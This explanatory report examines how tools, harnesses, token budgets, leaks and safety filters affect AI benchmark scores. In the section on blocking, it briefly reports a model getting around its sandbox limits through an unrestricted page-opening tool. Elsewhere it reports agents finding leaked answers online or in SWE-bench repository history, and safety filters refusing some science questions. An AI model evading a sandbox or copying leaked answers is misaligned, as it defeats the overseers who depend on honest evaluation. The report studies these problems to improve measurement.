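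MedMCQA is an older test built from Indian medical entrance exams, and many exam-preparation sites carry its questions. On the other five tests, leaks explain much less of the gain. The three explicit leaks found on HLE could have added at most 2 points. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure of up to 4% for HLE, but it seems to rest on comparing questions with and without search results from suspicious sites. A suspicious result is weak evidence of a leak, since on MedQA and MedMCQA the agent did worse on the questions that had them.

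A model can often find leaked benchmark answers through search without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Blocking, reviewing and regrading

Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE, both in search results and when a model opens a page. In its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited the model to opening addresses that had already appeared in search results or on earlier pages. It added this rule after finding that a model could use an unrestricted page-opening tool to get around its sandbox limits. Claude Opus 5 then read every transcript for signs of copying, and Anthropic marked the answer wrong in each confirmed case.

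Anthropic later improved its detection for Claude Opus 4.6 and found three more cases on HLE, which lowered the with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Three more cases on BrowseComp lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. These corrections cover only what the first check missed, so their small size suggests that the check was fairly thorough. They do not measure how much the model would have gained without any safeguards.

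Marking every flagged answer wrong can lower the score too much, because the model might have found the answer legitimately. When the new check flagged 11 BrowseComp questions answered by a team of Opus 4.6 agents, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the questions. The agents still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points, while the rerun lowered it by 0.24.

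Researchers can also search the logs for copied text. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that searches the web while writing programs that simulate small worlds. Its developers looked for any run of ten words shared by the retrieved pages and the official solution, and found none in 50 tasks. This check catches copied code but would miss a solution that a page explains in other words.

Software tests can leak answers even without internet access. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real bugs in open-source programs. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some of its test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official repair, and that a few agents had looked in that history. Blocking websites does not prevent this, because the answer is already inside the sandbox. The remedy is to remove the later history before the test starts.

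### More tokens and more attempts

Runs with tools often get a larger token budget than runs without them. On HLE with tools, Opus 4.6 could summarise its work whenever its context filled up and continue for up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic describes no such extension for the run without tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets added 8 to 12 points on HLE questions without tools, so a difference in budget could account for a good part of a reported gain. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic capped all HLE runs at 1 million tokens, with and without tools, which makes the comparison fairer.

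Extra attempts have a similar effect. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 25.6% on HLE in a single run with search tools. Three methods of combining several runs raised this to between 31.2% and 32.5% with the same tools. Choosing the correct answer whenever any run produced it would have given 49.0%. If a single run without tools were compared with several combined runs with tools, 6 or 7 points of the apparent gain from tools would therefore come from repetition.

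The simplest remedy is to give the model the same token cap and the same number of attempts with and without tools. It may still use more tokens in one condition than in the other, and tokens differ in price. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so a model that reads long tool outputs may use more tokens but cost less than one that reasons at length.

A better method is to run each condition at several levels of effort, plot score against cost, and compare the two curves at the same cost. Suppose a model without tools scores 40% at $1 per question and 47% at $4, and with tools it scores 52% at $4. The gain from tools appears to be 12 points if the baseline is the $1 run, but it is 5 points at equal cost. Anthropic publishes such curves for HLE and Chartography.

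Equal budgets still do not separate the value of a tool's output from the effects of the tool loop. Placebo tools, like those of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, are meant to separate them by accepting calls but returning nothing useful. But a placebo can itself lower scores, as the search engine without supporting documents did in *LiveBrowseComp*. Using that search engine as the baseline, instead of no search, would make the gain from search look 14 to 37 points larger.

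Comparing a tool with a placebo, such as a broken search engine, helps explain why the tool works. To estimate what users lose when a developer withholds the tool, it is better to compare against the model with no tool, because those users would rarely have a broken one instead.

### How much the harness matters

The largest known harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. Neither includes a code interpreter or a search engine.

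| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapted harness added 36 points and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

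OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, but the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

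According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both positions are reasonable, since the standard setup compares models under the same conditions and a setup with provider-specific settings measures what a customer would get. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists the model's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discloses only in a footnote that Astra used the adapted harness. Sol's score comes from the official harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is therefore 55 points, rather than the 92-point difference between the listed scores.

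The same mistake would distort the measured gain from tools if a developer tested a model in a bare harness without tools and in its own product with tools. On a test of single questions, the distortion would usually be smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to remember what it learned over many moves.

Harnesses also differ in how they supply documents. On OfficeQA Pro, scores with extracted text and code differ from scores with page images by 9 points, which is more than the average gain from a sandbox in any of the six fields that Cheng and colleagues tested. The set has only 133 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points and the true gap could be much smaller or larger. However, Anthropic reports that every model scores substantially lower when it has to work from the original PDF files.

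### Errors that hide the gain

Poorly designed or described tools make access look less valuable than it is. GPT-5.3 Codex gained 12 to 14 points on phone tasks from four convenience tools that gave it no new access. A test with only the shell would have underestimated what the model could do with a phone.

Technical failures and short time limits mostly affect runs with tools, which take longer and involve more software. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on the public Toolathlon leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's own measurement. In 11 of the leaderboard's 324 runs, the harness recorded no actions. These runs counted as failures, which explains nearly all of the difference. Anthropic also found that scores on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were very sensitive to time limits and computing resources, both of which version 4.0 raises.

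Safety filters can have a much larger effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 because its filters refused some science and security questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the hardest GPQA questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.6% when refusals counted as wrong.

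If a filter blocks the same questions with and without tools, and those questions would have gained as much as the others, the measured gain shrinks by the share of questions blocked. Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions in one independent test, which would hide about 9% of the gain. Long runs are more likely to be interrupted, because every step can trigger a filter. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on rebuilding programs, another model had to take over at least one turn in 72% of runs, although this affected less than 1% of all turns. Counting each interrupted run as a failure would have limited the agents' success rate to at most 28%.

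On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the safeguards probably explain some of the difference, but chance may explain some of it too.

Tests that are too easy also hide gains. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra used a sandbox to write its own maze solvers and other programs for each game. It had already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without a sandbox, so those programs could barely raise its score. Memorised answers hide gains too, because they raise the score without tools, whereas answers found through web search inflate the gains. If a test has spread across the web, its answers may be in both the training data and the search results, and the two effects then partly cancel out.

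Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the official answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. HLE's creators arranged their own review and put the share of faulty questions in this group at about 18%. Suppose a share w of the keys is wrong and a correct answer to those questions never gets credit. Then

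measured gain = (1 − w) × true gain.

If 18% of the questions are faulty (w = 0.18), a true rise from 60% to 90% is measured as a rise from 49% to 74%. The gain shrinks from 30 points to about 25, and the error reduction falls from 75% to 48%. Error reduction falls more because the faulty questions count as errors that no tool can remove.

Other tests have needed repairs too. In CritPt, a set of 71 theoretical physics problems, 31 problem statements were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted, and Anthropic asked experts to correct them. On ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds an existing program, Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests. Such repairs make scores more meaningful but hard to compare between companies.

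### Training with tools and testing by developers

A no-tools score can be unrepresentative even if the test itself has no flaws. Developers now train their models with tools, and training with a calculator always available does little to make a model good at long arithmetic in text. Testing that model without the calculator may put it in an unfamiliar situation, much as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its no-tools score would then be lower than that of a similar model trained to work without tools, which would make the measured gain from tools larger.

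The little evidence available does not show that training with tools damages performance without them. With its search switched off, Tongyi Deep Research beat the model it was built from by 2 to 7 points on all six of Wang and colleagues' tests. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in a sandbox, and its mathematics score without the sandbox rose by 5 points. Neither result settles the question, because the same amount of training without tools might have raised the no-tools score further.

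The right baseline depends on the decision being made. Someone who turns off an existing model's tools loses the measured gain. A developer who planned to sell a model without tools could train it to work without them, and would probably lose less.

Most pairs of scores for the strongest models come from their developers, who can test models before release and without the public version's filters. Developers can also afford the tests. One run of GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games cost up to $50,000. Outside testers may also need to keep their questions private. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.

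Developers also choose which scores to publish. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's HLE score only with tools, at 57.2%, so readers cannot calculate the gain from tools. It also reports the highest score across effort levels. If six levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the six would on average be about 2.5 points too high. Anthropic avoided this on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, by reporting Opus 4.6's score at maximum effort, 59.5%, even though the model had scored 62.7% at a lower setting.

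Where outside results exist, they often agree with the developers' own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. This agreement is some reason to trust the scores with tools, but less reason to trust the gains, because leaderboards seldom include a run without tools.

### What a sound comparison would report

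A sound comparison would use one version of a model with the same safeguards in both conditions, and would report refusals and technical failures separately from wrong answers. The questions would be newer than the model's training data, and someone who did not write them would have checked the answers. For tests with web access, the report would list the blocked sites, the number of answers reviewers found copied, and the score before and after correction.

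A fair comparison would give each condition a suitable prompt and harness, since forcing a model without tools into a tool-calling format lowers its score. Both conditions would keep the model's earlier reasoning and allow the same number of attempts, and the results would cover several levels of spending. A placebo condition would also be useful if the aim is to explain the gain.

The comparison would also show how individual answers changed. Suppose that, out of n questions, tools turn b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones. Then

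tool gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If a model answers 500 questions with and without tools, and gets 60 right only with tools and 20 right only without them, the gain is 8 points with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If only the two overall scores were reported, and both were near 50%, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Publishing the paired answers requires no extra testing and makes small gains much easier to tell from chance.

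*LiveBrowseComp* meets several of these conditions. Its questions are recent, other people verified the answers, and every model had the same sampling budget and answer format. No comparable paired results exist for code execution or computer use with the leading models of late 2026.

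## Does the gain grow or shrink as models become more capable?

Stronger models may gain more from a tool, for example because they write better queries and notice wrong results. But the gain may shrink if they already know the fact or can work out the answer in text.

Greater capability can both shrink and increase the gain from a tool. A tool improves the result on a task only if the model would fail without it and succeeds with it. As models improve, they fail fewer tasks on any given test without the tool, which leaves less room for gain, but they also get better at using the tool on the tasks they would still fail.

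### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest series of paired scores comes from HLE, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, some with images. The questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick internet search. In the runs with tools, Anthropic's models can search the web, open pages and run code, so the gain combines the benefits of search and code.

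In 2025, Han and colleagues found that search roughly tripled the HLE scores of Perplexity's agents, which implies an odds ratio of about 3 or more. The odds ratios for the 2026 models in the table are all much lower, except perhaps DeepSeek's.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Tool gain (points) | Error reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% | 1.69 |
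| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% | 1.39 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% | 1.39 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June figures) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% | 1.34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% | 1.29 |
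| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% | 1.19 |

The pairs for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from a table by R&D World (2026), which took them from the developers' documents. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes the DeepSeek pair from DeepSeek's model card, which does not specify the tools.

The gain from tools fell from 13.0 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1. Part of that fall probably comes from a smaller token budget. With tools, Opus 4.6 could use up to 3 million tokens, while Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, reports a 3 million token limit for that model too.

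The last three rows are a better guide because they all come from the September system card for Fable 5.1. In those rows, the gain falls from 7.0 points for Opus 5 to 6.0 for Fable 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. It also falls on the other two scales.

Some of the difference between these gains could be due to chance. A single run through 2,500 questions gives a score with a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing two gains involves four scores, so the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points if the scores were independent. The true figure should be smaller, since Anthropic normally averages five runs and every model answers the same questions. The 2.9-point fall in the gain from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore probably real, but the one-point difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 may be due to chance.

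Gains of this size are also small compared with the effect of other settings. AllThings.How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on HLE at low effort and 55.4% at its second-highest setting, a difference of 12.4 points. Scores also vary by several points between testers. The Decoder reports runs in which Opus 5 and Fable 5 both scored 53%, which is 4 to 5 points below even Anthropic's no-tools figures. Comparing one tester's no-tools score with another's with-tools score could easily double the measured gain or erase it.

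### Which errors do tools still fix?

A falling gain can mean that tools have become less effective or that fewer errors are left for them to fix. To tell which, one can split the errors a model makes without tools into those that tools fix and those that remain. The tool gain equals the first group minus any right answers that tools turn wrong. The table shows, in percentage points, how both groups changed between an older and a newer model.

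| Test | Models | Errors that tools fix | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Opus 4.6 → Fable 5.1 | 13.0 → 4.1 (−68%) | 47.0 → 35.0 (−26%) |
| HLE | Opus 5 → Fable 5.1 | 7.0 → 4.1 (−41%) | 36.4 → 35.0 (−4%) |
| Chartography | Opus 5 → Fable 5.1 | 53.4 → 43.6 (−18%) | 17.0 → 13.8 (−19%) |

On HLE, the errors that tools fix shrank by a much larger proportion than the errors that remain with tools. From Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the errors that tools fix also accounted for about two thirds of the total reduction in errors (2.9 of 4.3 points). A plausible reason is that newer models remember more facts and calculate more reliably in text, which is much of what search and code provide. The questions they still miss with tools seem to require something else.

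If tools had removed the same share of errors for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 4.6, the gain would have been 8.5 points. So about half of the 8.9-point fall in the gain is because there were fewer errors to remove, and about half is because tools removed a smaller share of them. From Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the smaller share accounts for about three quarters of the fall.

The result is different on Chartography, which tests the reading of specialised charts. Errors with and without tools shrank by almost the same proportion, so tools removed about 76% of errors for both models. The gain in points fell by almost 10 only because Fable 5.1 made fewer errors without tools. A newer model may be better at estimating positions on a chart by eye, but measuring them with code still corrects most of its errors.

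The odds ratio on Chartography fell from 11.6 for Opus 5 to 9.2 for Fable 5 and 8.4 for Fable 5.1, so whether tools have become less useful for charts depends on the scale used to measure the gain.

On BenchCAD, in which models reconstruct industrial parts, the gain from tools shows no steady trend as models become more capable. Tools raised the score by 0.455 for Opus 5, 0.299 for Fable 5 and 0.406 for Fable 5.1. They closed 72% of the gap to a perfect score for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but only 48% for Fable 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 gained much more from the tools on this test.

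The HLE scores could also be approaching a limit. The five Claude models from Mythos Preview onwards score between 56.6% and 60.9% without tools and between 63.6% and 65.0% with them. If faulty questions kept any model from scoring much above 70%, the gain would have to shrink as the no-tools score approached that limit. If the limit were 70%, tools would have removed 43% of the avoidable errors for Opus 4.6 and 45% for Fable 5.1, so they would not have become less effective.

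A limit that low is possible but not well supported. HLE's creators estimate that 18% of questions are faulty, but that estimate covers only chemistry and biology. If it held for the whole test and capped scores at 82%, tools would have removed 31% of the avoidable errors for Opus 4.6 and 19% for Fable 5.1, which is still a clear fall.

A cleaner set of questions would help settle this. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split equally between knowledge and reasoning. If search becomes less useful because models have memorised more facts, the gap between scores with and without tools should shrink mainly on the knowledge half.

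### Finding the code to change

Commercial models differ in many ways besides capability, including their training data and the tools their developers provide. Models in an open-weight family can differ in size while sharing much else. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the experiment, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis with the most striking result.

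Each model read a bug report and listed which functions in a software project needed changing. An answer counted as correct if its first ten entries included every function that the real repair changed. Each model attempted each of the 500 tasks five times with each set of tools.

With the basic tools, a model could search for exact text, read files and list folders. The full set added a search by meaning and a code graph, which shows how functions and files are connected. Bellam also tested models with only the bug report and no access to the project. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models. The last two columns are in percentage points, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

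| Model size | No access | Basic tools | Full tools | Gain from basic tools | Further gain from full tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.9% | 8.9% | 16.6% | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 4 billion | 7.1% | 11.4% | 21.4% | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| 8 billion | 9.2% | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 14 billion | 12.4% | 28.2% | 35.4% | 15.8 | 7.3 |
| 32 billion | 16.1% | 28.9% | 31.4% | 12.8 | 2.6 |

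Bellam's main result is that the further gain, shown in the last column, was on average 6.3 points larger for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models than for the 32-billion one (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9). The gain rose with size up to 4 billion parameters and was smallest at 32 billion, where it narrowly missed the registered standard for a real effect. Gemma 4 showed a similar pattern, but its largest model often ran out of steps or context and gave no answer in 55% of its runs, so its small gain is weak evidence about its need for tools.

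The gain from basic tools shows the opposite trend, rising from 1.3 points for the smallest model to 12.8 for the largest, with a peak of 15.8 at 14 billion parameters. Larger models were much better at finding their way around a project with only a text search. The comparison is less exact than Bellam's main one, because the models without access had one turn to answer and only two attempts per task.

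The same thing happened on 300 tasks from after the models' release, which they could not have memorised. Basic tools added 1.0 point for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The full set added a further 11.4 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one. The total gains were nearly equal, at 12.4 and 12.8 points, but the smaller model needed the more specialised tools to get there.

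Withholding the specialised search but leaving basic access would barely lower the 32-billion-parameter model's performance, but withholding all access would hurt it slightly more than it would hurt the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Needing an answer and using it

Bellam also measured the two opposing effects separately. With basic tools, the 1.7-billion-parameter model came across all the right code in 27% of its runs, the 4-billion model in 37% and the 32-billion model in 63%. The full tools raised these figures to 51%, 61% and 70%. The largest model had the least to gain because it usually found the code even with basic tools.

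To test how well models use what they find, Bellam inserted the output of one extra text search before the model's first turn. This output included either the functions that needed changing or only irrelevant ones. Showing the right functions raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 16.4 for the 4-billion and 21.4 for the 32-billion. After adjusting for how often each model would have found the right functions by itself, Bellam estimates that the models turned newly shown functions into a correct submission about 9%, 24% and 40% of the time, respectively.

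So the larger model needed the tools less and used their output better. If these were the only two effects, the measured gain should roughly equal the extra discoveries multiplied by the rate of use. For the 32-billion-parameter model, about 5 points of extra discoveries times 0.40 gives 2.1 points, close to the measured 2.6. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the calculation also gives 2.1 points, but the measured gain was 7.7.

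Formatting may explain much of the difference. Small models often failed to write a location in a valid form, and the specialised tools print locations that a model can copy. Among runs with at least one valid location, the gains for most of the Qwen3 models shrank to 2–3 points. But formatting cannot explain the whole benefit, because a placebo version of the tools, which returned random functions in the same format, did worse than the real tools for eight of the nine models. With the placebo, Qwen3-1.7B and the smallest Gemma model scored 2.0 and 4.4 points lower than with basic tools.

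Checking only whether the model named the right files is a coarser measure, but it avoids most of the formatting problem. On this measure, the full tools added a further 15.2 points for the smallest model and 2.4 for the largest, so the decline with size does not depend on how models write function names.

Longer reasoning also reduced the gain from the specialised tools. When Bellam let the 4-billion-parameter model reason before acting, the gain fell from 10.1 points to 5.2. For the 14-billion-parameter model it fell from 7.3 to 4.8, although that drop could be due to chance.

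Even with all the specialised tools, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 points lower on 1,250 tasks than the 32-billion-parameter model with only the basic tools. The difference ranged from 0.4 to 7.4 points depending on the wording of the prompt.

### Fewer tokens or better answers?

A tool can also help by reducing the number of tokens a task takes, and this benefit may change differently as models become more capable. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared text search with a language server, a program that code editors use to find where each function is defined and called. Unlike text search, a language server ignores comments and unrelated functions with the same name.

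Xu gave three Claude models two kinds of task. In the first, the models had to find the file that a bug report refers to, and Xu measured the average number of tokens per successful run. In the second, they had to list every place in a project that calls a given function. Xu scored those lists with F1, which combines the share of listed places that are correct with the share of real calls that the model found.

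| Model | Tokens with text search | Tokens with language server | Change in tokens | Change in F1 on the listing task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% | +8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 920 | 971 | +6% | +7.2 |

On the first task, the language server saved tokens only for the weakest model, Haiku. With text search, Haiku often got lost among irrelevant matches and needed more than 13 turns per task, while the stronger models found the file quickly. Xu concludes that a language server helps weak models compensate for their limitations but is unnecessary overhead for strong ones.

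On the second task, accuracy improved mainly for the two stronger models, Opus and Sonnet. Haiku's gain was less than a fifth of theirs, although Xu describes the benefit as independent of the model. With the language server, every place that Opus and Sonnet listed was a real call, compared with 93% of those Haiku listed. The language server thus saved more tokens for weaker models but improved accuracy more for stronger ones.

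These are preliminary results from six bug reports and five functions in one Python library, with three runs of each, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. Xu found a much larger effect when comparing different functions. In a second project, the language server raised F1 by 55 points for the function parseAccept, where only 7% of the text matches were real calls, but gave no gain for decodeBase64, where every match was a real call. The model was the same in both cases. As in Bellam's experiment, a specialised tool helped most where the simpler one worked badly.

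Giving a model a better tool does not guarantee a benefit, partly because the model may not use it. When the models had both text search and the language server, they used the language server for only 0% to 6% of searches on the first task. Even Haiku rarely used it, though it would have cut Haiku's token use by a quarter. On the listing task, the models used it about half the time, but Opus still scored no higher than with text search alone.

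### Calling tools through code

Some forms of access help only once a model has learned to use them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making the same tool calls. The model usually writes a structured request for each call, but it can instead write a Python script that can make many calls at once. The study tested 14 models on 309 tasks, and the table shows ten of the models.

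| Model | Structured requests | Python script | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
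| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +1.6 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that scripts help newer generations of models and hurt older ones. This is evidence that the gain grows with capability, but it is weaker than it seems.

The three large losses have the same cause. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote a backslash and the letter n where a script needed a line break, so any script longer than one line failed to run. This specific fault doesn't follow the order of release, since GPT-5.4 mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5, which did not have the problem.

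The newest models gain from scripts in large part because they score lower with structured requests. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 8.4 points lower than GPT-4o when both used structured requests, and with a script it scored only 2.2 points higher than GPT-4o did with structured requests. Among the Claude models, the small and relatively old Haiku 4.5 gained more than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5.

The evidence that more capable models gain more is stronger for long sequences of calls. On 52 tasks with 2 to 20 calls each, scripts raised Opus 4.8 from 80.8% to 94.2% and Sonnet 5 from 80.8% to 96.2%, but lowered Haiku 4.5 from 88.5% to 73.1%. The functions in this experiment only recorded their inputs, so a model writing a script had to work out each intermediate result itself, which favours stronger models. Even here the pattern is not general, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.8 points. Because there were few tasks,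 each score is also uncertain by about 6 to 12 points.

The results show how the form of access interacts with a model's skills, but they do not measure what a model would lose without tools, because all these models had the same functions available in both conditions.

### Why a gain can rise and then fall

A simple model explains how one tool can look like a complement at first and a substitute later. Imagine a test with 100 tasks in order of difficulty. A language model of level c solves the first c tasks without tools and the first 1.5c with them, up to the limit of 100. The gain on this test is

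F(c) = min(1.5c, 100) − min(c, 100).

| Level c | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Gain on the 100-task test | Gain if harder tasks are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The tool is equally effective at every level, since it always lets the language model solve 50% more tasks. The gain on the fixed test peaks at a level of about 67, then falls because the test has no harder tasks left. Adding harder tasks keeps the gain rising.

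Now suppose that badly handled calls also make every model fail five tasks it would otherwise have solved. Tools then lower the scores of models below level 10, which gain fewer than five tasks from them, and of the strongest model, which has nothing left to gain on this test. A negative gain can therefore mean either that a model is too weak to use a tool or that it doesn't need one.

Tools can lower a model's score when it lacks the skill to use them, or when it can already do the task well without them. Qwen3-4B did worse at mathematics with Cheng and colleagues' sandbox than without it until it was trained there, so the problem was a lack of skill in using the sandbox. GPT-4.1-mini did worse with Zhang and colleagues' calculator on school arithmetic that it could already do well unaided.

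Most of the comparisons above cover only part of this curve. In Bellam's experiment, the additional gain from the full tools grows with model size up to 4 billion parameters and is smallest at 32 billion. The gain from basic tools grows over most of the range. The HLE results fit the later part of the curve, where the score with tools has almost stopped rising and the score without tools is catching up.

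The simple model assumes that tools remain equally effective, but on HLE newer models seem to have learned part of what the tools supply. How far such learning can replace search depends on the age of the facts. Each generation of models can memorise more of the past, but not what happens after its training. In *LiveBrowseComp*, models without tools scored below 2% on questions about the previous 90 days.

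### Tasks that come within reach

Adding tasks that require a working environment extends the test, as in the hypothetical case in the last column of the table. A model without access scores zero or close to it on these tasks, so all or nearly all of its score with access counts as a gain. Scores on business software, desktop and scientific tasks rose quickly during 2026, and the measured gain rose with them.

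The gain from tools can change suddenly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Relative to a model without a command line, the gain from access grew by about 60 points in one generation. On HLE, the gain from search and code fell by about 3 points between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

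The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the same interpretation of a large improvement on another test, the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Mowshowitz argues that Fable 5.2's result alone establishes that it can handle tasks that were previously impossible, but finds it not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 on most ordinary work. The extra capability matters mainly on long and difficult jobs, which usually need files and programs.

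Testers are also moving towards such tasks. In the October 2026 version of its index, Artificial Analysis gives 60% of the weight to five tests in which a model works in a software project, a command line, business applications or a large collection of files. Another 10% goes to physics problems that models now attempt with a code-execution tool as standard. As a result, fewer tests measure what a model can do without tools.

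This shift makes it hard to state an overall trend. Testers drop tasks that models have mastered and add ones that they still fail, so the average gain across current benchmarks depends heavily on which tasks they choose. The value to users also depends on the tasks they bring. Someone who keeps asking the same kinds of questions will probably lose less from a restriction each year, while someone who gives each new model harder work will lose more. Data on how people's requests change as models improve would show which case is more common.

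### Results that do not fit

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest exception to the falling gain on HLE. Its no-tools score is close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but it gained 17.3 points from tools, compared with 13.0 for Opus 4.6 and 10.8 for GPT-5.5. With tools it outscored Opus 4.8, whose no-tools score is 7 points higher. DeepSeek may have concentrated its training on tool use, or its test may have allowed more tokens or left more copied answers in the results. Whatever the reason, a model's no-tools score is not enough to predict how much it will gain.

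The level of skill below which tools do harm seems to depend on how hard the tool is to use. The smallest model in Bellam's experiment, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 5.8 points from tools that work in a single step, while the much larger Qwen3-4B lost accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' sandbox, where it had to plan its own work.

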